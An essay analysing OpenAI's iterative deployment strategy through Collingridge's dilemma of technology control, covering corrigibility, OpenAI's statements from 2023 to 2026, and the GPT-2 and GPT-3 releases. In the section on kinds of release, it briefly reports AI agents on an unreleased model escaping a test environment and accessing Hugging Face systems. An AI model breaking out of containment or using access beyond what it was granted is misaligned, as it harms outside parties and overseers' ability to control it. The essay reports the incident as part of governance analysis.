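# Iterative deployment as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma: can one AI model's release teach us to steer the next?

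## The Collingridge dilemma and Collingridge's own answer

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People who assess new technologies for governments and research funders still start from it.

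The dilemma now also applies to artificial intelligence. A current AI model is a program whose behavior comes from training rather than from rules that engineers write. Its developer uses huge quantities of text and other data to adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs are useful, and nobody can tell from those numbers everything the model will do. Developers release a model by letting people outside the company use it, either through a service that the developer runs and can alter, or by publishing the numbers for anyone to copy. They release models in series, each usually more capable than the last. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment and says it supplies the missing knowledge while there is still time to act on it. Collingridge had worked on gradual strategies some forty years earlier, and he set stricter conditions for their success than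 the dilemma alone would suggest.

### The two horns

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's unwanted consequences only if they know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and are able to change it to prevent them. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reports his argument that at least one of these conditions is often missing, which makes control "difficult, and not rarely impossible". At first, too little is known about the harm to justify intervening, and later, intervention is "costly and slow".

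His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government or manufacturer could have changed the car's design and use with little trouble, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution, lead in gasoline, drain on oil or changes in social life that followed. These effects are now well known but hard to change. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and today's the control horn.

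People at the time did see some harm from cars. In the trade paper Commercial Motor, *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) gives dust as the main cause of feeling against the car. Hansard (1906), the British parliamentary record, has a member asking a minister about the danger to health and damage to property from dust raised by motor traffic. The minister had forwarded such complaints to a Royal Commission. Early use therefore gave the authorities some knowledge of the car's harms, but only of those that a small number of cars caused on the roads of the day. Studying dust, however closely, would not have revealed the effects of millions of cars.

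Collingridge never put his dilemma in the form of a strict argument. Croy did so for him, and the more useful of his two versions runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who tries to control a technology either predicts its consequences early or reacts to them as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails, because it is unreliable.
3. Reaction fails, because the developed technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt at control fails, for one reason or the other.

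The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Research on better forecasting challenges premise 2. Collingridge thought that challenge was hopeless and disputed premise 3 instead. Croy himself rejects premise 1 because most technologies sit somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Iterative deployment is hard to place among these responses, since a developer who practices it reacts to one model's effects in order to predict the next one's.

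Taken literally, the dilemma implies that technology can never be controlled. *The Social Control of Technology* describes control as difficult and only sometimes as impossible, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, holds that experience has refuted the extreme reading. Industrial democracies have cut many known burdens and limited many new ones over the past forty years. In one of the article's examples, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, but they largely caught up. The article still treats the tension between knowledge and control as real and widespread, though its severity varies from case to case.

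Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The distinction is even less clear for a series of products. A newly released AI model is at the start of its life, but people may have been using such models and building businesses on them for years.

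### Entrenchment

Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for what makes late control hard. A technology is entrenched when so many habits, products, contracts and sources of income depend on it that changing it means changing much else. He emphasized how technologies come to depend on one another. Refineries, filling stations, repair shops and suburbs laid out for drivers all grew up around the gasoline engine, and a government that wants to replace the engine has to deal with every one of them. The engine itself is no harder to redesign than it was in 1908, and modern engineering probably makes it easier. In the preface to his 1980 book, quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, Collingridge describes such a technology as "so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" that control becomes extremely difficult. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a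 train on a track.

The problem is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasizes the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Even where a technical change would be cheap, some people's incomes depend on preventing it.

Entrenchment can also reinforce itself. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the hedging circle, which he found in energy planning. Planners fear shortages, so they assume high growth in demand to be safe. Suppliers build large central power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. Since the planners count only a shortage as a serious error, smaller local supply or better efficiency always looks riskier. This makes it harder to learn from use. Rising use is weak evidence that the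 original decision was right, because the decision helped to produce it.

Collingridge thought competition made the problem worse. Rival firms or countries may take one design so much for granted that they compete only to improve it and stop looking at alternatives.

### Corrigible decisions

Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve prediction, and Collingridge thought they would fail in principle. In the standard theory of rational choice, a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and takes the option with the highest expected value. Nobody in 1908 could have written that list for the motor car. Collingridge called this kind of choice a decision under ignorance, as distinct from a decision under risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known.

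If mistakes are certain and no one can say which, the sensible aim is to make them easy to repair. A decision is corrigible, in Collingridge's sense, when people can discover a mistake in it "quickly and cheaply", and when the mistake does little damage, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. (AI safety researchers use the same word for a system that accepts correction from its operators. Collingridge applied it to decisions.)

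The definition packs several quantities together, and a rough sum separates them. The notation is not his. Let M be what it costs to keep watch for errors, h the harm that a mistake does each month while it stands, F the months it takes to find it, U the months it takes to undo it, and C the cost of the remedy, which Collingridge called the control cost. Then the loss from a mistake is about

M + h × (F + U) + C.

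A decision can do well on one term and badly on another. A cheap test finds lead paint on a wall in minutes, so F is small for anyone who tests, but removing the paint from a city's houses takes decades and a lot of money.

Collingridge regarded this advice as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He warned that time is a "powerful closer of options". He also recommended technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice, once found and corrected, will "make little difference to the final pay-off". When the cost of a remedy can't be known in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.

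Much of this depends on size and lead time. Suppose a utility expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity in ten years. It can order one large station that takes ten years to build, or add ten small ones that take two years each. In the fourth year the forecast collapses. The utility with the large station has spent heavily on a project that it cannot use or easily stop. The other has a few small stations in operation, perhaps one or two under construction, and can stop ordering more. It has given up economies of scale and may have paid more per megawatt. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge drew from his case studies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. The cases were nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

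Collingridge said that corrigibility, controllability and flexibility are all expensive. Part of the expense is monitoring, which he defined as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Unlike an ordinary evaluation, which tests whether a system does its job, monitoring in his sense is a search for damage, including kinds of damage the designers never considered. He wanted it to continue long after a technology had become established.

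### Roots and neglected parts

Collingridge's answer applies Karl Popper's philosophy of science to decisions. Popper held that scientists can never prove a theory, only fail to refute it, so good inquiry exposes its errors early. Collingridge likewise rejected the view, which he called justificationist, that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand. He instead judged decisions by how well people can recover if they turn out to be wrong.

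The political side of Collingridge's answer comes from Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist who argued in 1959 that governments do better by "muddling through" than by comprehensive planning. Lindblom meant making small changes to the existing state of affairs, with continual adjustment among the parties affected. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, places Collingridge in this tradition, alongside Popper's "piecemeal social engineering" and the philosopher John Dewey. He contrasts it with the more common response to the dilemma, anticipating harm at the design stage. In the gradual approach, which closely resembles iterative deployment, people introduce a technology step by step, monitor its social effects and use what they find to improve both the technology and its introduction.

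van de Poel treats any technology with little operating experience behind it as a social experiment, and he is careful about what experience covers. Engineers have more than fifty years of it with nuclear reactors, and in some respects nuclear energy is no longer experimental. For the storage of waste over as much as 10,000 years, the same half-century counts for very little. A long record therefore settles only the questions that it had time and occasion to test. He adds that such experiments need ethical limits as well as conditions for learning, because members of the public bear the harm.

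Genus and Stirling reviewed how Collingridge is used in the literature on responsible innovation, which concerns how societies should steer research. They found that it often cites his dilemma but engages little with the rest of his work. Readers often reduce his remedy to watching for errors and fixing them. That leaves out his advice on scale, open options, competition and the hedging circle, all of which concerns the choice of technology before anything has gone wrong. Collingridge even said that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. On that view, introducing a dangerous technology in small steps is no remedy if the steps cannot be reversed.

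The other neglected part is accountability. Collingridge distrusted experts who judge a technology while working for the industry behind it. He used Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, as a warning of what happens when a few experts dominate a field. Kehoe's findings came to establish a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". A company can use trial and error without meeting this requirement. If it alone decides when to release a product, what counts as an error and whether the repair is good enough, no other group has a veto.

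Genus and Stirling consider Collingridge's account incomplete. He never explains how to determine who is affected, or how those people could exert influence against stronger interests, and his preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change that seem to call for large, urgent action. Liebert and Schmidt worry instead that anyone who took his criteria seriously might develop no new technologies.

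### Croy's objection

The most damaging criticism concerns ignorance itself. Croy starts from Collingridge's admission that corrigibility costs money and asks how anyone is to spend it wisely. A developer who pays a price P for extra corrigibility hopes to shorten F and U or to lower C. If p is the chance that a serious mistake occurs, the purchase is worth making only when

P < p × (h × months saved + saving on the remedy).

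In 1908 nobody could have estimated h for air pollution, let alone p. Nor could anyone have estimated the cost of monitoring, since people had neither the foresight nor the instruments for it. So a developer choosing among several directions cannot tell which is the most corrigible, or how much of a limited budget to spend on being able to find and fix errors. The advice is hardest to use in the early days of a technology, when Collingridge thought it mattered most.

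Croy argues that keeping options open does not free Collingridge from the need to predict. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remains is always practically infinite. People want desirable options, and they have to predict which ones those will be. The mistakes that flexibility guards against may also turn out to be rare or trivial. When a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS or a race to be first to market, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible path.

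Collingridge offered an answer in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he imagined a controller who must choose which of two systems to steer through an unpredictable environment. The controller cannot know the payoffs but can know how each system responds to the controls, so flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself". Croy replies that nobody develops a technology for its flexibility; people want benefits that exceed costs, and both depend on the environment.

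Collingridge and Croy are each right about a different part of the calculation. How long a system takes to alter (U), and much of what the alteration costs (C), are largely facts about the system. The utility in the example knew before construction that one design took ten years and the other took two. If two options are otherwise alike, a decision-maker can prefer the one with the smaller U and C whatever h turns out to be. But once the more corrigible option costs more, the choice depends on p and h, so Croy's point stands in that case. The best way to defend Collingridge is to concede that his approach needs some prediction and to work out how little is enough.

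Regulating a new technology, or judging how corrigible it is, often takes little knowledge of its specific effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology need not cause harm in a new way. Its energy use, emissions and waste obey familiar physics and chemistry, so regulators can know what to measure before they understand the product. Croy similarly argues that the consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. He also applies Collingridge's test to two kinds of educational software. He judges programs that advise a teacher more corrigible than programs that decide in the teacher's place, because teachers can adapt when something unexpected happens. To reach that judgment, he needed only some general experience of automation and to know whether the teacher or the program made the decisions, not a forecast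 of what would go wrong in a particular classroom. His final view is milder than his objection. He thinks developers should always include some corrigible options among those they pursue, and that slow, piecemeal development helps because it produces fewer mistakes in a given time and leaves longer to respond to them.

Good control can also make up for poor knowledge. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts its safety record, like that of civil aviation, as a success. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and competent organizations ran a limited number of facilities or standard designs and spread the lessons of small failures among them. Both judgments may be correct, because the article measures success by deaths, while much of Collingridge's complaint was about size, capital and lead time.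 The article adds that knowledge becomes inadequate again after each significant innovation in such a system, because risks then change in several ways at once.

All of these replies depend on mistakes leaving time for repair. In the sum above, harm builds up month by month, so finding a mistake sooner reduces the total. When a mistake does all its damage on the first day, finding it quickly prevents none of that damage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the same reservation about its own success stories, which count as successes only if nature is forgiving and does not collapse suddenly.

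For a gradual strategy such as iterative deployment, then, what happens between the steps matters more than their size. A developer can release ten models, each a little more capable than the last, and still be acting incorrigibly if the faults of one are unknown when the next is released, or if customers have built so much on a model that no one will withdraw it. Applying Collingridge's definition to a release means asking how quickly and cheaply people can find its errors and undo them.

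## What iterative deployment means and how the argument for it runs

Under iterative deployment, OpenAI releases an AI model, watches what people do with it and what goes wrong, and uses what it learns to make the next, more capable model safer. The company has defended this practice since 2023, though by late 2026 it was attaching stricter conditions to it.

### OpenAI's statements from 2023 to 2025

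OpenAI made the early case for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post that describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that ideas which seem right in theory often turn out strangely in practice. It therefore planned to release weaker systems first and learn from them, so that developers would rarely have only "one shot to get it right". If the first system able to do great damage is also the first that anyone has operated outside a laboratory, its developer has no earlier mistakes to learn from and may get no chance to correct new ones.

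Collingridge would have recognized two more of the post's reasons. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult, and that the best way to handle problems such as bias and job losses was a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It also wanted people to work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that many people at the company favored a slow takeoff, a gradual rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because that would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

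OpenAI also wrote that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because releases helped malicious users or sped up an unsafe race. It gave no measure for recognizing such a shift. It expected the transition to AGI to go quickly in its final stages even if it began slowly. Iterative deployment depends on having time between releases, so it would be hardest to carry out in those stages.

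OpenAI restated the principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published shortly before March 7, 2025, which contrasts two pictures of progress. In a discontinuous world, AI goes from solving toy problems to changing everything in a single moment. Weak systems teach little about the powerful one, so developers can only rehearse by treating today's models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, an early language model. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system", so release "aids rather than opposes safety". The company said it had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research,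 accused the company of rewriting its own history and tilting the burden of proof toward release.

The contrast conflates continuity in usefulness with continuity in harm. A line of models can become steadily more useful while a particular harm appears all at once. For example, models may write slightly better code each year until one can break into a computer that its predecessor could not.

OpenAI conceded part of this in the same post, writing that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The caveat already applied then, since OpenAI said it was moving to a "new paradigm" of models that reason through a problem in written steps before they answer. It also allowed that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it might test the model in secure settings, give it only to trusted users, or release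 tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

The 2025 post gives three purposes for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The third is a reason to release anything at all. Adaptation is an odd reply to Collingridge, because it means people change to suit the technology. In 2023 OpenAI welcomed the prospect of society and AI evolving together, but Collingridge would have seen this as the growth of habits, products and rules that make a technology hard to change. Only the first purpose addresses the lack of knowledge that creates the dilemma.

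### Kinds of release

OpenAI uses "deployment" broadly. A footnote to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its plan for catastrophic risks, defined it as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". Several practices on that spectrum are easy to confuse, and an example can help distinguish them. A developer has a model, A, in public use and has just finished training its successor, B.

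In testing before release, staff and outside testers give B prepared tasks and try to make it misbehave. Because the testers choose the tasks, they mostly find the kinds of fault they thought to look for. Next, the developer's employees may use B for their daily work, which is internal deployment. The developer may then make a limited release, giving B to fifty chosen companies and monitoring what they do with it. If it reviews the results, opens B to paying subscribers, and reviews again before opening it to everyone, it has carried out a staged release.

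All of these practices produce evidence about B from B itself. Iterative deployment also uses evidence about B from A, because what the developer learned during A's months in public shapes how it trains, tests and guards B. The practices can be combined, but none requires another. A company could release every model to everyone on its first day and still use what it learned from each one to develop the next, or it could release a single model in stages and never build a second.

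None of these distinctions marks the point at which a model can first harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a controlled environment where OpenAI was testing them and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. A company that doesn't release a model avoids misuse by customers, but it can't assume that the model's mistakes will affect only the company.

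### The argument in five premises

OpenAI's statements contain the parts of an argument without setting it out in steps. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Release shows faults and harms that testing before release misses.
2. The predecessor's record in use is good evidence about the successor.
3. The errors that developers make on the way are small enough to survive.
4. The lessons arrive, and developers use them, before the next release.
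5. A developer can still change or withdraw a release that goes wrong.

If all five premises hold, developers can learn what harm their models do while they can still prevent or undo it. Premises 1 and 2 answer the prediction horn by giving a source of early knowledge. Premises 3 and 5 answer the control horn because, if they hold, a mistake leaves something to repair and someone able to repair it. Premise 4 connects the two by requiring that the knowledge come before the next decision.

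OpenAI argues for premise 1 by pointing to the limits of theory. It wrote in 2025 that it does not assume it can predict every problem, and that it must test systems in the real world "beyond laboratory experiments". It repeated the point in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after employees using a new model ran into failures that the company's tests had not caught. If testing found every problem that use reveals, release would add risk without adding knowledge. The premise also requires somebody to notice the problems, because a developer learns nothing from a harm that nobody connects to the model, even if thousands of users suffer it.

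The argument depends most on premise 2. The developer learns about A by releasing it, so the knowledge comes late for A, as Collingridge predicted. The argument escapes the dilemma only if late knowledge about A is also early knowledge about B. If A's record is a poor guide to B, each release is in effect a new technology, and the developer would learn little about the next release even after many earlier ones.

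OpenAI has supported premise 3 by arguing that weak models do little damage. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its plan for severe risks, the company wrote that its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. But it added that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could, so it expected this reason for confidence to stop applying soon.

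Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later made the value judgment behind premise 3 explicit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports his view that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh gave a fuller account in *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*. Altman could not promise that there would be no major cyberattacks, fraud or misuse, but he did not accept truly catastrophic risk, including a serious loss of control over AI. Someone can agree with him about which harms are acceptable and still doubt that gradual release keeps every error within those limits. The argument needs that factual claim too, because one catastrophic error can end the learning altogether.

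Premise 4 can be written as an inequality. Let F be, as before, the months it takes to find a fault, R the months it takes to build the lesson into the successor's training, tests or safeguards, and T the months between releases. The lesson arrives in time only if

F + R < T.

If a fault takes three months to surface and two to address, a developer that releases a model every six months can do so before the next release. A developer that releases every three months ships the successor with the fault still in it, probably to more users, and can correct it in the model after that at the earliest.

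The argument needs premise 5 even though lessons from A help B when nobody can withdraw A. A goes on doing harm in the meantime, and B will have faults of its own that somebody has to be able to undo. Customers who have built their work around the way A behaves may also resist a successor that behaves differently, and then the developer will know what to fix but be unable to fix it. In 2023 OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should "pull a model from production use", but such standards are useful only if pulling the model is still practical.

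The premises also pull against one another. A's record is the best guide to B when the two are nearly alike, yet the errors made with A are most likely to be small when A is much weaker than the systems people fear. Small steps are the natural compromise, since each model then resembles the last and danger rises slowly. But they cost time. If capability grows at a rate g and each release advances it by a step s, then

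T = s / g.

If capability grows 12 points a year on some scale, steps of 6 points give a release every six months, enough for the five-month lesson above. Steps of 3 points make neighboring models more alike but leave only three months between them, which is too short. A developer can shorten F and R by watching more closely and working faster. Otherwise, small steps with enough time between them require a lower g, which means slowing down. At 6 points a year, steps of 3 points would again leave six months.

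Wide use causes a similar conflict. As more people use a model, they are more likely to run into its rare faults, but more of them will also object when the developer changes or withdraws it.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In April, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that the early worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but had led the company to iterative deployment, which he ranked among the most important things it had figured out. He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, since the company also had to make its systems safe in themselves. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

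Altman also predicted that the behaviors emerging in new models would become "increasingly difficult to predict", and gave this as a reason to deploy iteratively and learn from the results. The prediction supports premise 1, because testers will miss more, but it counts against premise 2 just as strongly, because the next model's behavior will also be harder to predict from the last one's.

OpenAI's language changed after the Hugging Face incident. Altman told Fortune that "we're in a different league now", in an interview that Mint summarized, and pointed to faster improvement between successive models. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote that after three years of rapid progress he expected the next few to bring "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" if development continued on its current path. He also wrote that researchers have no satisfactory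 theory of how models generalize to situations not covered in training, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concluded that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In the terms used above, he expected s to grow and wanted g to fall.

On November 18, 2026, at the DealBook Summit in New York, Altman again named iterative deployment as OpenAI's strategy and described that year's incidents as lessons. He said the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that he also said it "would be very bad" if companies treated the next four years as they had treated the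 last four.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same day, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires the model to pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. OpenAI wrote that it was pacing both development and release, that it had paused some internal training, and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025 it had described the steady growth of AI as a fortunate circumstance that helped safety. By late 2026 it was treating steadiness as something that developers have to impose. The change makes premise 4 easier to defend, because a developer willing to wait can lengthen T. This defence depends, though, on the developer continuing to wait while its competitors release models.

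In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 to mark ChatGPT's fourth anniversary (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and proposed shared safety standards for the industry. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI had already written in *AI progress and recommendations* that developers should release a superintelligent system only if they can "robustly align and control" it, that is, make it act as people intend and stop it when it doesn't. So on OpenAI's own account, developers can't wait until they release such a system to learn whether it is safe. They must know beforehand, from weaker models and private tests.

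### The straight shot

The rival strategy is to build in private and release late. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, left to start Safe Superintelligence on that plan. The company's *Superintelligence is within reach* describes it as the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory for safe superintelligence, "with one goal and one product". It would sell nothing before then, so that it could "scale in peace".

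The case for this rests mostly on competition. A company that sells models has to keep up with its rivals, which takes money and compromises safety. In a November 25, 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarized in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever said that the market forces developers into difficult trade-offs and that it would be nice to ignore it and "come out only when we are ready". A laboratory with no products can also spend its computers and staff on research instead of on serving customers.

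By then Sutskever was less sure of the plan. When Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because there was great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. Patel argued that airplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superhuman AI would be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the plans differ in "what is the first thing that you get out of the door".

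Later in the interview he said he had changed his mind over the past year: "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He hedged on whether this would alter his company's plans. His reasons also differed from OpenAI's. He said people find it very hard to imagine an AI much more powerful than today's, and that reading an essay about one persuades them far less than seeing one work. Once they see it, he expected governments and the public to want to act, rival companies to cooperate on safety, and developers to become "much more paranoid". Because this argument is about warning people, it would hold even if we could learn nothing about the next model's faults from the current one's.

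Measured against the five premises, the straight shot avoids some risks and makes others worse. A company that releases nothing along the way avoids causing small harms and has no customers to resist changes to its product. But it must know what the system will do before its first release, so it depends entirely on private testing, which OpenAI says is never enough. If that first product is already superintelligent, releasing it gradually limits how many people use it at first but doesn't make it weaker, and limiting access may not protect against a system that can act beyond its initial users.

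Sutskever thinks that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out", and that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of system that will matter most. If he is right, today's releases would still warn the public, but developers would be learning from them about a family of models that does not include superintelligence. OpenAI's caveat about different training methods covers this case.

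## What past releases taught their developer

OpenAI's evidence that private testing is never enough comes from its own releases. It has described at length what it learned from three of them: the language model GPT-2 in 2019, its successor GPT-3 from 2020, and an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. These cases support premise 1, that release reveals faults and harms that testing misses, less strongly than OpenAI claims.

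### GPT-2 and the harm that did not appear

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, using 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could sometimes write a page of coherent prose. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

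Language researchers reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some claimed that OpenAI only wanted media attention.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, pausing after each larger version. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model on November 5.

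| Release, 2019 | Parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University produced the scores by surveying people on how credible they found text from each version. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65. Doubling the size again added only 0.19, and OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason to publish the full model. The reasoning resembles premise 2, since OpenAI used the effects of smaller versions to judge a larger one. But this was an easy case, because OpenAI had already trained the full model and could let Cornell measure it directly.

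OpenAI's staff watched public forums for misuse of GPT-2. They found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode. Those people seemed to understand little about machine learning, but the report warns that states and other skilled groups are harder to monitor. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

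How much this absence of evidence proves depends on how well OpenAI could see. It had published the model's parameters, so anyone could copy them and run GPT-2 on a private computer. Let d be the chance that OpenAI would have noticed a serious misuse if one had happened. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that there was none by

1 / (1 − d).

The value of d might be 0.8 for a careless spammer who boasts on a forum, which raises the odds fivefold, but 0.1 for an intelligence agency, which raises them by about a tenth. The monitoring therefore provided fair evidence about amateurs but almost none about the professional disinformation campaigns that had worried OpenAI.

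OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to research partners before publishing them, and learned more from the partners about what the model could do. One partner, a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's researchers also built a program that recognized about 95% of the full model's output. If machines wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website and the program were right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 posts that people wrote. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

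OpenAI could have learned all of this without releasing GPT-2. The public release also showed that few people seemed eager to misuse the model, and it revealed a use that OpenAI had not predicted. In February the company had listed writing assistants, conversation programs, translation and speech recognition as likely benefits. By July a product called DeepTabNine was using GPT-2 to complete programmers' code.

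### The quarrel over what GPT-2 showed

OpenAI's 2025 post treats the episode as excess caution that came from its old, discontinuous view of AI progress.

Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI lists among the writers of its original GPT-2 post, rejects this history. In a reply on X, quoted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that the GPT-2 launch "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment". He said that OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. He added that none of this caution came from thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

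His larger complaint is about the burden of proof. If GPT-2 becomes the standard example of needless alarm, anyone who wants to hold back a later model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping". He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's reading. In its February post, OpenAI gave misuse by people as its reason for withholding the model and didn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. In its May update, it explained the pauses as time to evaluate the effects of release after each stage, which is close to a definition of iterative deployment. There is also some support for OpenAI's reading, since the company described the staged release as a test case for developers of future powerful models and said in February that it expected safety and security concerns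 about publishing to grow. GPT-2's release was therefore partly a rehearsal, but a company can rehearse for gradual progress as easily as for a sudden jump, and nothing OpenAI published at the time shows that it had a sudden jump in mind.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi, who broadly accepts iterative deployment, argues that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. When critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, nobody knew what the effect would be. It turned out to be "nothing", but he thinks iterative deployment is meant to test guesses about a model's effects while the developer can still turn it off. This gives the GPT-2 release slightly too much credit, because OpenAI could not turn off a version that people had already copied and could only decline to publish the next one.

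The harmless outcome doesn't show whether OpenAI was too cautious. If a well-informed person in February 2019 would have put the chance of serious misuse at one in ten, caution would look wasted nine times out of ten, even if it was worthwhile. OpenAI's caution delayed researchers who wanted the full model by about nine months. Whether the delay was justified depends on how its harm compares with the harm from serious misuse, multiplied by the probability of that misuse. Brundage argues that OpenAI later judged the decision by its result without making this comparison.

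### GPT-3 and the misuse nobody had ranked highly

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model for people to copy. An API lets programmers send text to a model on the developer's computers and get its output back. OpenAI started with a small group of users, reviewed what they planned to build and limited how much they could generate. It could therefore see far more of how people used the model than it had with GPT-2. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), eight of its staff, including Brundage, described what they had learned from two years of this.

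OpenAI had most feared influence operations, which are organized campaigns to sway public opinion by deception. Earlier campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand, so the company capped the length of text that GPT-3 would generate. Once people were using the model, OpenAI "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse it for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

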